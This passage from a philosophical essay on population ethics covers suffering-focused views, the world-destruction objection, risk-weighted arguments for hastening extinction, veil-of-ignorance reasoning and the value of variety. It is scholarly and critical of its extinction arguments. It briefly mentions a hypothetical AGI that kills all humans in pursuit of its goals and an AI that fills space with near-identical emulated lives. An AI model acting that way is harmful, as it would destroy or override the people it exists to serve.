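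Mogensen explains why this doesn't follow, using an example that starts with one person at level 5. On the asymmetry, adding two people at level 1 doesn't make the outcome worse. If one of the new people then falls from 1 to −1 while the other rises from 1 to 5, the outcome seems to improve, since the gain is twice the loss. So a population with lives at 5, −1 and 5 isn't worse than one with only the original person, although it contains a life that isn't worth living. The argument for extinction depends on the false assumption that a bad change and a neutral change must together be bad.

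Similar reasoning makes it hard to show that survival is better. Suppose one person has a life at level 5, and adding a second person at level 1 would raise the first to 6. Two lives at 5 would be better than one at 6 and one at 1. But on the asymmetry, two lives at 5 are no better than the original life alone at 5, so one at 6 and one at 1 can't be better than it either. The added life, though worth living, would cancel out the benefit to the original person.

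People can also reject the procreation asymmetry and remain focused on suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* points out that someone can believe creating happy people is good and still deny that their happiness outweighs intense suffering.

### What each view would build

So far, every life in the fixed-budget example has turned out as planned. Suppose instead that one life in 1,000 goes wrong and ends up at −10, while using the same resources as the others. If suffering counts s times as much as happiness, each life planned for level w contributes on average

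$$0.999w - 0.001 \times 10s = 0.999\left(w - \frac{s}{99.9}\right)$$

The weight therefore acts like a critical level of about 0.01s. With a weight of 100, the critical level is about 1 and the best level rises to about 2.42. The view favours fewer and better lives, because each extra life adds another chance of disaster. Once the weight passes 999, even a life planned for the cap of 10 isn't worth the risk. The last column below shows the number of lives at −10 if R is a million.

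| View | Best planned level | Number of lives | Share of the greatest possible total | Lives at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (weight 1) | about 1.01 | about 0.495R | 100% | about 495 |
| Weight 100 | about 2.42 | about 0.146R | about 71% | about 146 |
| Weight from about 495 to just below 999 | 10 | R/101 | about 20% | about 10 |
| Weight above 999 | none | none | 0% | none |
| Absolute or lexical | none | none | 0% | none |

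A weight of 1,000 and a lexical view both favour the empty future here, but if only one life in 10,000 goes wrong, a weight of 1,000 again favours creating people. A lexical view favours creating nobody as long as any lives go wrong, and so does a threshold view if a life at −10 is beyond its threshold.

These figures assume that lives that go well contain no suffering. Suppose instead that each contains one unit of suffering, so a life at level 3 has four units of happiness. If the weight applies to suffering within lives, a weight of s acts like a critical level of s − 1, even without errors. A weight of 2 then has about the same effect as a weight of 100 did before, and a weight above 11 rules out even lives at the cap.

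### Safety and the settlement of space

Giving extra weight to suffering makes safety much more valuable. If suffering has a weight of 100 and one life in 1,000 goes wrong, eliminating those errors, if that were possible, would be worth up to about 59% of the budget, compared with about 1% on the total view.

At cosmic scale, there could be an enormous amount of suffering even if only a tiny fraction of lives went badly. If each of 10²¹ stars supported a billion lives, and one life in a trillion went terribly wrong (the last two figures are invented), a billion billion lives would be terrible. People who worry about s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) therefore care less about how good the future is on average than about how bad its worst parts could be. Bergman recommends extreme caution about actions that could create vast populations with a lot of extreme suffering, even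 if there were also great happiness.

Knutsson collects considerations for and against human extinction on this view, many of them from the writer Brian Tomasik. Extinction would stop humans from multiplying suffering beyond Earth. But if humans survived, they might reduce the suffering of wild animals, and if they didn't settle space, aliens might do so and cause more suffering. The cause of extinction also matters. Tomasik considers AGI the only known technology that is highly likely to kill all humans, but an AGI that did so might then create far more sentient beings as it gathered resources for its goals.

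It is unclear whether human settlement of space would increase suffering overall, so the case for making it safe is stronger than the case for preventing it. Delaying settlement would lose little value even on the total view, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. The loss is even smaller on a view that gives little weight to missed happiness, unless somebody worse would settle space first.

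### The world-destruction argument

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to require killing everyone. Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection in Swedish in 1955 against his own theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. The argument has three premises:

1. Painlessly killing everyone would lead to less suffering than any alternative.
2. If so, negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right.
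3. It would be wrong.

Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human at once. Mogensen notes that this wouldn't necessarily minimise suffering, because other animals would remain. Even if all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again. Bergman adds that nobody can end all sentience and prevent its return, but that doesn't settle what would be right if somebody could. Threshold views face this question too because, according to Mogensen, it may be virtually certain that some future life will fall below the threshold unless we set it almost unimaginably low.

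It is easier to reject the inference that an act is right because it leads to less suffering, since a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what people may do. Vinding points out that defenders of an asymmetry between suffering and happiness have often combined it with other values that prohibit destroying the world. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead replaces negative utilitarianism's hedonistic theory of value with one based on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

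Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism, which combines the total view with a duty to bring about the best outcome, has the same problem. It implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who would have slightly more wellbeing in total. It also implies that killing everyone without replacing them would be right if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. It is hard to judge whether suffering outweighs happiness even in the lives of animals we know well. When two experts rated the lifetime welfare of American chickens raised for meat on a scale from −10 to 10, one gave 3 and the other −8.

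A traditional utilitarian might answer that their theory recommends killing everyone in fewer situations than negative utilitarianism does. Knutsson doubts that there is a clear way to count the situations. In some, only the traditional theory favours killing, because the beings who replaced those killed would have more happiness but also more suffering. Knutsson also thinks that killing to prevent something worse, as when someone puts down an injured animal, is less objectionable than killing to create extra happiness.

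The comparison undermines the argument as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism to negative utilitarianism. It doesn't answer people who reject both theories because they think killing everyone would be wrong in either case. It also leaves a separate objection about value unanswered. After the replacement, the world would contain even more wellbeing than before, whereas after the elimination it would contain nobody. Many people would think the empty world much worse, even if it came about without any killing.

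In practice, many people with suffering-focused views favour cooperation and better safeguards over extinction, partly because they aren't certain of their own views and partly because they share the world with people who value survival and happiness. Knutsson argues that compromising with these people makes negative utilitarians more likely to achieve their most important goals. Some also reason that their own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere in a very large universe will do. If they feel free to destroy what others value, they should expect more of those agents to do the same to them.

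Bergman adds that irreversible actions need special caution when one group can take them alone. Suppose ten groups could each end the world, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should. The chance that at least one reaches this conclusion is about 65%. Bergman therefore recommends waiting for a robust consensus, or setting up ways to prevent anyone from acting alone.

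These reasons depend heavily on circumstances. An agent powerful enough to succeed without help has less to gain from compromise, and Knutsson points out that the dispositions best for most people might not be best for a president or a dictator. Bergman's approach is to work out the correct ethical theory and then add cooperative safeguards to it. A ranking of outcomes by the suffering they contain doesn't include those safeguards, so anyone who gave such a ranking to a powerful agent would have to state the prohibition on killing separately.

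## Caution about the worst outcomes

Suffering-focused views make people cautious by changing how they rank outcomes. Someone who counts happiness and suffering equally can be just as cautious because they don't want to gamble with the whole future. They might rank every certain outcome as the total view does and still turn down a good chance of paradise because it comes with a small chance of hell.

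### Expected value and fanaticism

The expected value of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 people saved. The usual practical argument for maximising expected value is that luck evens out over many independent gambles, so someone who follows this rule will almost certainly do better in the long run. But a civilisation has only one long-run future, and if it goes badly, there are no further gambles to make up for it.

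If value has no upper limit, maximising expected value also leads to fanaticism, the claim that any guaranteed good is worse than any nonzero chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome. Suppose a civilisation could either guarantee ten billion lives at level 10, a total of 10¹¹, or take a gamble with one chance in 10²⁰ of producing a total of 10³² and otherwise produce nothing. (A billion lives at level 1 around each of 10²³ stars would add up to 10³².) The gamble has an expected value of 10¹², so a civilisation that maximises expected value should take it, although it would almost certainly end up with nothing.

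This seems absurd, but it is hard to avoid. Suppose we start with the guarantee and repeatedly cut the probability of success by 1% of its current value, each time making the prize enormously larger. Each change looks like an improvement, since a 99% chance of a vastly better future seems better than a certainty of the original one. After about 4,600 changes, the probability is below one in 10²⁰. Anyone who would still prefer the guarantee, however large the final prize, must say that at some step no prize could make up for a 1% cut in the probability. People who hold superiority views must accept the same kind of break somewhere between Mozart and muzak.

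We could ignore very small probabilities, but many small risks can add up to a large one. A person who ignores any chance below one in a million would ignore 100 million independent dangers that each have a one in ten million chance of happening, although at least one of them almost certainly will. Another option is to put a ceiling on value, so that no prize can be big enough to make up for a tiny chance of winning it.

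### Risk-weighted expected utility

A more moderate kind of caution gives extra weight to worse outcomes without ignoring any. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates it with a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Every new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50. Yet it seems perfectly rational for her to choose the first, and diminishing pleasure from additional species can't explain that choice.

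Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for choices like Sheila's. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values u₁ to uₙ. Start with the worst value, which is guaranteed. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

$$\text{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

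The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(x) = x², a chance of one half counts as only a quarter, which makes the chooser cautious.

For example, if r(x) = x², a gamble with equal chances of 100, 200 and 300 is worth about 156, although its expected value is 200. The guaranteed 100 counts in full. The two-thirds chance of at least 100 more gets a weight of four ninths and adds about 44. The one-third chance of another 100 gets a weight of one ninth and adds about 11.

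Sheila's gamble is worth 100 × r(½). If r(x) is x raised to a power, any exponent above about 1.03 makes the guaranteed 49 species the better choice. With an exponent of 1.5, she would choose even a guaranteed 36 over the gamble.

Many people make choices that fit this theory but not expected utility theory. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) describes the best-known case, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. People typically prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility theory, the first preference implies that an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite, so no assignment of utilities to the money can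 justify both. Risk-weighting can justify both, because moving from 99% to certainty may count for more than moving from 10% to 11%.

Risk-weighting doesn't avoid fanaticism. With an exponent of 1.5, one chance in 10²⁰ counts as one in 10³⁰. The prize has to be ten billion times larger to beat the guarantee, but a large enough prize still does. A tiny chance of catastrophe counts one and a half times as much as before, so someone with this attitude is even more easily moved by remote threats of vast suffering.

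### What caution would build

The previous section considered a population in which one life in 1,000 goes wrong. If the errors are independent, caution about the total makes almost no difference, because in a population of many millions we can be nearly certain that about one life in 1,000 will go wrong. Caution matters more if all the lives would share any flaw, as copies of a single digital mind might, because then either every life goes as planned or none does.

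Suppose that if the plan fails, every life in the fixed-budget example ends up at −10. If a planned life is at level w and r is the weight on success, each unit of resources is worth

$$\frac{r\,w - 10(1-r)}{1+w^2}$$

This has the same best level as a critical-level view with k = 10(1 − r)/r. The table compares expected value with exponents of 1.5 and 2.585. An exponent of 2.585 makes the worse half of the possibilities count five times as much as the better half. Mogensen reports that Buchak considers this close to the limit of what is reasonable.

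| Rule | Best planned level, failure chance 1 in 1,000 | Best planned level, failure chance 1 in 10 | Failure chance above which building nothing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | about 1.01 | about 2.6 | 50% |
| Exponent 1.5 | about 1.02 | about 3.7 | about 37% |
| Exponent 2.585 | about 1.03 | about 6.4 | about 24% |
| Worst outcome only | none | none | any |

Reasonable caution hardly affects a plan that is very likely to succeed. If the plan is less likely to succeed, caution favours fewer, better lives. Only someone who judges a plan solely by its worst outcome would refuse to build whenever there is any chance of failure.

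### A case for hastening extinction

Pettigrew uses risk-weighting to challenge longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve the lives in it. The model assumes the total view, restricted to human pleasure and pain, and includes four possible futures:

- In the long happy future, humanity survives for a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time, and nearly all of them live extraordinarily good lives. One year of such a life is the unit of value, so this future is worth 10¹⁹.
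- The middling future is either long and mediocre or shorter and happier, and is worth 10¹¹.
- In the extinction future, humanity dies out within a century after mediocre lives, for a value of 10⁴.
- The long miserable future is as bad as the long happy one is good, so it is worth −10¹⁹.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
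| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 0.985 |
| Extinction | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can keep their money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end to humanity, would raise it by the same amount. Either donation would change the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion to their original values.

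By expected value, the Happy Future Fund is easily the best choice. It adds about a billion years of extraordinarily good life, compared with about 7,000 years of ordinary life from saving a hundred young children. But with an exponent of 1.5, the ranking reverses. The miserable future then gets almost five times as much weight as the long happy one, though it is only a hundredth as likely. Giving to the Happy Future Fund lowers the risk-weighted value by about 9 million units, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about the same amount. A donor needn't be very cautious for the ranking to reverse, since an exponent of about 1.41 is enough. In Sheila's position, a donor with that exponent would want a guarantee of at least 38 species before giving up the gamble.

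The version published in *The Monist* (2024) uses the same values and probabilities but replaces the birds with happy people whom Sheila could bring into existence. Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as advice. He suspects its conclusion is wrong but can't say which step is mistaken.

One weak point is the value assigned to the middling future. If that future lasts a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, a value of 10¹¹ makes an average year of life in it worth only a hundred-millionth of a year in the happy future. If an average year were worth even a millionth, the middling future would be worth 10¹³, and the Happy Future Fund would again be the best choice with any of the exponents above, because nearly all the probability taken from extinction goes to the middling future. Pettigrew's middling category includes futures in which many people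 are miserable, so a low total isn't absurd, but happiness and misery would have to cancel out very closely.

The reversal also comes more from giving the happy future less weight than from fear of misery. An exponent of 1.5 multiplies the weight of the miserable future by only 1.5, but it divides the weight of the happy one by more than 300, because that future is very unlikely. If both long futures were 10,000 times as likely, the happy one would get about 21 times as much weight as the miserable one. So the argument should worry people who think a wonderful future is very unlikely more than those who think we have a good chance of one.

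Pettigrew shows that the result holds under other changes, such as a different probability of extinction. It is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. If art and science are good in themselves, the happy future might be worth three times as much, which would restore the original ranking with an exponent of 1.5 but not with 1.6.

### Whose attitude to risk?

So far, the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone by arguing that when our choices could harm other people, we should consider their attitudes to risk and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. He imagines eight climbers roped together in worsening weather. Three would rather turn back and five would rather go on, but the leader has no time to ask them. If she fell, everyone would be badly hurt. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, even though most of the group would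 accept the risk.

Buchak defends a stricter principle. If we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. Since we don't know the attitudes of future people, we should be very cautious in choices that mainly affect them. Pettigrew objects that this would forbid a gamble even if the chance that the person affected would reject it were only one in a million.

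In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that we need to consult other people's attitudes at all. The climbers' leader may simply have a duty not to expose others to serious harm without their consent. This would also explain why it seems fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without first finding out how the friend feels about gambling. Pettigrew can account for this case only by limiting his principle to cases that involve harm.

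They also point out that our choices affect which attitudes to risk future people will have. Suppose you could have a child in your turbulent twenties, who would have an even chance of a very happy life or a very unhappy one, and would grow up cautious. Or you could wait until your settled thirties and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child you have, that child's attitude to risk implies that you should have made the other choice.

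We could avoid this by judging each option only by the attitudes of the people who would exist if we chose it, but that approach can favor a worse gamble. Suppose you will have a child with an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever you live. A child raised in the city would love risk, while one raised in the suburbs would be cautious but slightly better off whether happy or unhappy. Judged by each child's own attitude to risk, the gamble looks better in the city, so on this approach you should move there. That is a strange reason to choose the city, since the child would have the same chances of slightly worse lives.

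Mogensen's objection starts from how Pettigrew combines people's attitudes to risk. Two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, can each have 5 units of welfare for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have the risk function r(x) = x², which gives a one-in-two chance of the better outcome a weight of only a quarter. Pettigrew's method applies a shared risk function to total welfare, and it ranks the toss higher because the total is certain to be 11 instead of 10. But the toss is worth only 2.75 to each person, so both would refuse it. If we are cautious because we respect people's attitudes to risk, we should presumably respect this refusal.

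Respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out what each option is worth to each person and only then adding up the results. This is difficult when the population varies, because it isn't clear what a gamble is worth to someone who may never exist. Mogensen considers grouping outcomes by which people exist in them, working out each person's risk-weighted welfare within each group, and then applying the risk function again across the groups. In his example, the only change is adding a person with a worthwhile life to one possible outcome, yet the score falls from about 6.7 to 4.6. This happens because two outcomes now contain the same people, so the method groups them together and counts the same risks differently. Mogensen knows of no method that respects people's attitudes when the population is fixed and also gives acceptable results when it varies.

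This seems to be a serious problem for the claim that everyone should be cautious on behalf of future people. It doesn't undermine the first half of Pettigrew's argument, because a cautious donor may still apply their own attitude to the total.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a more practical reply to that half. Even if avoiding a long miserable future matters most, we could work against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming instead of hastening extinction, which would shift probability from the miserable future to the middling and happy ones. For a given reduction in the risk of misery, this is better than extinction whatever our attitude to risk. Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely. People want children, so few would agree to die out voluntarily, and the other ways of ending humanity, such as catastrophic climate change or a war with powerful new weapons,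 could leave survivors in a terrible world.

These considerations make the comparison between the Happy Future Fund and the Quiet End Foundation much less relevant in practice, though they don't show that the Happy Future Fund is better in the original model. A cautious person who could either make survival safer or prevent it would do better to make it safer.

### The veil of ignorance

Attitudes to risk also bear on how to distribute welfare between people. In a thought experiment called the veil of ignorance, people choose between distributions without knowing which person they will turn out to be, so they have no reason to favour anyone in particular. From behind the veil, an unequal outcome looks like a gamble even if it is guaranteed to happen.

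The economist John Harsanyi supposed that the person choosing has an equal chance of being each member of the population and maximises expected welfare, and so chooses the distribution with the highest average. Rawls gave people behind the veil no probabilities and had them consider only the worst position they might occupy, so they choose the distribution whose worst position is best (maximin). In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak agrees with Harsanyi that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone, but assumes the chooser is as cautious about risk as is reasonable. This leads to rank-weighting, which gives everyone some weight but the worse off more.

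An example with Bob at 100, Ann at 200 and Cecil at 300 shows how the three approaches differ. A cautious chooser with r(x) = x² values an equal chance of being each of them at about 156, as in the earlier gamble. This chooser gives the three lives weights of five ninths, three ninths and one ninth, the same weights Buchak gives them. If everyone could instead have 150, Rawls's chooser would switch, while Harsanyi's chooser and the cautious chooser would keep the unequal distribution. At 160 the cautious chooser would switch too, and only Harsanyi's would keep the unequal distribution.

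These arguments assume a fixed population, and the best plan in the fixed-budget example changes greatly depending on how we extend them. If the chooser is certain to exist, Harsanyi's argument gives the average view, so the best plan is lives at level 10. If instead the chooser is equally likely to be any of a fixed number of possible people, and not existing counts as zero, the argument gives the total view, and the best plan is lives at level 1.

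A cautious chooser who might not exist would go further in the same direction. With r(x) = x², doubling the number of lives makes the chance of existing count four times as much, while doubling everyone's welfare only doubles the value of the gamble. The best plan is then about 0.75R lives at level 0.58, as it is under square-root prioritarianism. So caution behind the veil can favour a larger and poorer population than the total view does. Mogensen would reject this version because he finds it incredible that people who never exist have any level of welfare, even zero.

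The probabilities are also open to dispute. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects to Buchak's assumption that people behind the veil can treat themselves as equally likely to be anyone. Rawls wanted these people to choose principles for a society's main institutions. To use the assumption for that, they would need to know how many people would end up in each social class under each principle, which depends on wages, technology, people's tastes and much else. Even if they could know this, Weithman thinks they should ignore it, because principles chosen in the light of such facts couldn't then be used to criticise those facts. This is a good point about Rawls's question, but it matters less for ranking outcomes, because the description of an outcome already includes how many people are at each level.

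In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Stefánsson 2019), the people behind the veil have some idea of their chances but aren't sure of them. Suppose one coin is fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. With both coins, you have no more reason to expect heads than tails, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. They are averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about the chances themselves.

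Stefánsson argues that aversion to ambiguity is a kind of caution about risk, so anyone who follows Buchak in giving people behind the veil the most cautious reasonable attitude should make them averse to ambiguity as well. On his theory, the result is a form of egalitarianism in which how much a well-off person adds to the value of the outcome depends partly on how well off everyone else is. But Stefánsson also allows that the thought experiment may not be able to settle the dispute between Harsanyi, Rawls, Buchak and himself, because they reach different conclusions from slightly different assumptions about what people behind the veil know and how they feel about risk.

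### When the outcomes themselves are uncertain

The veil creates a different problem when we are uncertain what our choices will lead to. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel, 2020) shows this with two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. The example uses the Gini weights, which give three quarters of the weight to the worse-off person and one quarter to the better-off. Cat and Dan apply the same caution to their own welfare, giving three quarters of the weight to the worse of two equally likely results.

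| Plan | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Rank-weighted score in each state | Worth to Cat | Worth to Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38 | 26 |
| D | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39 | 29 |
| E | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32 | 32 |
| F | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31 | 31 |

We could score the distribution in each state first and then apply the risk weights to the scores. C is then worth 32, and D is worth ¾ × 29 + ¼ × 39 = 31.5, so we should choose C. But Cat and Dan would both prefer D. D's only drawback is that society's score might be low, a risk neither of them faces individually.

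We could instead work out what each plan is worth to each person and then weight the people by rank. This respects what Cat and Dan both want, but it has a worse fault. D is again worth 31.5 and E is worth 32, so by this method we should choose E, although D has the higher score in both states. We would know before choosing E that we would regret it whichever state was real.

Nebel argues that someone behind the veil would consider four equally likely positions together, rather than use either method. They don't know whether they are Cat or Dan, or which state is real, and they have no reason to deal with one uncertainty before the other. With the matching weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1 sixteenths, from worst to best, D is worth 32, F is worth 31, and C and E are each worth 30. So they should prefer F to both C and E. But C has a better distribution than F in both states, and Cat and Dan would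 both prefer E to F, so the method that the veil supports has both faults.

This happens because the person behind the veil looks only at four numbers and ignores which belong to the same person or state. C and E have the same four numbers, 24, 32, 32 and 56, so they count as equally good, although the person who is badly off in one state is Dan in C and Cat in E.

The problem doesn't depend on these particular weights. Nebel proves that no rank-weighted view can both respect what everyone prefers and avoid options that are worse in every state, provided that either option is permissible when everyone is indifferent between them. The same is true of any other view that isn't separable. Some people will accept one of these failures. Overriding unanimous preferences seems the less serious one when we are ranking whole futures, because the alternative is to choose a plan that we know will turn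 out worse.

Accepting both drawbacks is much harder to justify, especially for Buchak, who appeals to the veil because she wants choices that we can justify to each person. Cat and Dan would both rather have E, so choosing F is hard to justify to either of them. Nebel concludes that supporters of rank-weighting should stop relying on the veil. They could still rely on Buchak's analogy of a chain and its weakest link, but we can't use it to work out how much risk a society should take.

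## Valuing variety and setting a ceiling

Rank-weighting and risk-weighting give different weights to welfare levels, but like the other views so far, they depend only on those levels and not on what the lives are like. On the total view, it makes no difference whether the R/2 lives in the best fixed-budget plan are all different or all copies of one life. If one design for a mind yields even slightly more welfare per unit of resources than any other, the best plan is to copy that design and create nothing else.

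### The monoculture problem

Forethought calls this the monoculture problem and illustrates it with two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and the lives differ enormously in personality, interests and achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. William MacAskill, who wrote the essay and developed its ideas with Christian Tarsney, thinks Variety is better. But two principles that almost all views in population ethics accept imply that it is worse:

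- Pareto: if the same people exist in two outcomes, and one outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is the better outcome.
- Anonymity: if two outcomes have the same number of people at each welfare level, they are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains only a musician at level 10, a gardener at 9 and a mathematician at 8.

1. Raise the gardener and the mathematician to 10, without changing what kind of lives they lead. By Pareto, this is an improvement.
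2. Replace them with two copies of the musician, also at 10. The welfare levels stay the same, so by Anonymity the outcome is equally good.

Three identical musicians are therefore better than the original three people. Rejecting Anonymity blocks step 2, but Pareto alone would still imply that the gardener and the mathematician should themselves live exactly as the musician does, at level 10, if they could. So MacAskill restricts both principles to comparisons in which the types of life stay the same.

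Homogeneity ranks higher on the total, average and critical-level views, and also on egalitarian views, since everyone in it is equally well off. The two worlds tie on the best-life view because they have the same best life, and on the absolute form of negative utilitarianism because neither contains suffering.

Homogeneity would probably also take fewer resources. Kent (2017) points out in *Replication Ethics* that if digital people came from brain scans, a thousand copies of one person would need one scan instead of a thousand. Engineers would also have to make the software efficient only once.

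A reader of Forethought's replies to comments suggested that the problem depends on what welfare is. If a good life requires relationships with people unlike oneself, people in a world of clones can't have the best lives. We could still copy a whole community, such as an improved Earth, but the reader found this much less troubling than copying one person.

### Is variety good in itself?

The idea that a world is better for containing many kinds of good things is old. According to the principle of plenitude, which goes back to Plato, a perfectly good God would create many forms of worthwhile life and not just the best one. More recently, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but not boredom, and spends the rest of time replaying a single excellent experience.

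Wei Dai tests the intuition about copies in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. In the thought experiment, you learn that everyone you know lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in sync. The organisation that runs them is short of money. It can either keep one copy for certain or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of copies is one either way, but Wei Dai prefers the guarantee and infers that extra copies add little value. A commenter pointed out, though, that someone who valued every copy fully could make the same choice out of risk aversion.

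Kent's example avoids this problem by removing the risk. In it, Alice, Bob and many others are dying, and we can scan their brains and let them live on inside sealed computers. We can run N different people once each, or Alice's life N times. Kent distinguishes replication futility, the view that running Alice's life N times is no better than running it once, from replication inferiority, the weaker view that N runs of her life are worse than N different lives. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices are less good than a billion different people.

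Whichever view is right, it can't apply only to perfect copies. If a glitch briefly changed the shade of one pixel in Alice's visual field, the value of her life would hardly change, so N slightly different Alices must be worth about as much as N identical ones. Kent concludes that an AI that maximised the number of emulated lives, with the sole qualification that identical lives have no independent value, would probably fill space with trivial variations on one life.

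MacAskill offers several arguments that variety has value in itself. In one, a civilisation uses all its resources to repeat a single wonderful moment, so another moment that is very slightly less good, but still better than anything anyone has felt so far, never happens. Forethought describes this as a tremendous loss. Most of us would also choose a long life of many wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if the repetition never bored us. The first *David* also seems to have had more value than each later replica.

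Critics reply that we don't hold welfare constant when we judge these cases. In the forum discussion of Forethought's essay, Paolo Lammens argued that we can't imagine repetition without boredom, so we count the boredom against Homogeneity even though the example excludes it. Another commenter, JKM, was unmoved by novelty that nobody enjoys, such as a polar bear taking a route across the ice that no bear has taken before.

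One way to test this is to remove the memory of repetition. A reader of the replies on Forethought's view imagined choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, with no memory of having had either, and would pick the amazing one even if it were a repeat. That choice seems reasonable, and it weakens the argument from variety within a life. It doesn't refute the judgement about whole worlds, which some people find plausible without thinking about their own lives.

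### A ceiling on numbers

An older family of theories, variable value views, puts a ceiling on how much extra people can add but doesn't reward variety. Thomas Hurka proposed such a view in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave one a formal statement in 1989. These views multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population size but never passes a limit. One simple version is

$$V = \bar{w}\,\frac{nN}{n+N}$$

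where N is a constant. When n is much smaller than N, the fraction is close to n, so V is close to the total. When n is much larger, the fraction is close to N, and V depends almost entirely on the average.

In the fixed-budget example, the best level on this formula is

$$w = \sqrt{1 + \frac{R}{N}}$$

up to the cap. A small budget calls for lives near level 1, as on the total view. With R = 8N the best level is 3, and once R reaches 99N it is 10. A rich civilisation would therefore put quality first. The formula also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If N is ten billion, then ten billion lives at level 10 score 50 billion, while no number of lives at 0.1 can score more than one billion.

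But the formula shares some of the average view's problems. If N is 100 and 100 people live at level 10, the score is 500. Adding 100 people at level 1 lowers it to about 367, while adding one person at −10 lowers it only to about 493. The formula therefore implies the Sadistic Conclusion again. Since it uses only welfare levels, a civilisation that followed it could still fill its worlds with copies of one life.

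### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill's Saturation View puts the ceiling on each kind of life or experience instead of on the whole population. It treats the possible types of experience as a landscape in which similar types lie close together. An experience's type covers qualitative features such as content, complexity and emotional tone, but not welfare level.

Each experience adds intensity, in proportion to its welfare, at its own place in the landscape and at places nearby. A concave function φ then converts the intensity at each place into value. The function rises more slowly as intensity grows and never reaches 1. Good and bad experiences have separate intensities, I⁺ and I⁻, and the value of a world is

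$$V = \int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^+(s)\big)\,d\mu(s) - \int C(s)\,\varphi\big(I^-(s)\big)\,d\mu(s)$$

where s is a place in the landscape, μ measures the size of regions, and C(s) is the most value available at s. The sum of all these limits is finite, so there is a ceiling on the value of the whole world.

Forethought illustrates this with a toy version that has nine types in a three-by-three grid. A life of any of the eight outer types must have a welfare level of at least 0.01 above or below neutral. It divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. A life of the central type must be within 0.01 of neutral, and affects only its own cell. In each cell, an intensity of x contributes

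$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{x+1}$$

Suppose two lives of a corner type have levels 3 and 5, a life of a neighbouring edge type has level 6, and a life of another corner type has level −4. The first corner type divides its 8 units equally among four cells, and the edge type divides its 6 units equally among six, including those four. The four shared cells therefore have an intensity of 2 + 1 = 3 and contribute 0.75 each. The other two have an intensity of 1 and contribute 0.5 each, so the positive total is 4. The bad life divides its 4 units among four cells, which subtracts 0.5 for each, or 2 in all. The world is worth 4 − 2 = 2, although its total welfare is 10.

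Copies of a corner type can affect only four cells, and copies of an edge type only six, so no monoculture can score 6 or more. A population with all eight outer types can score as close to 9 as we like. The table compares edge-type copies with the same welfare divided equally among the eight outer types.

| Total welfare | Copies of one edge type | Eight types equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
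| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| No limit | just below 6 | just below 9 |

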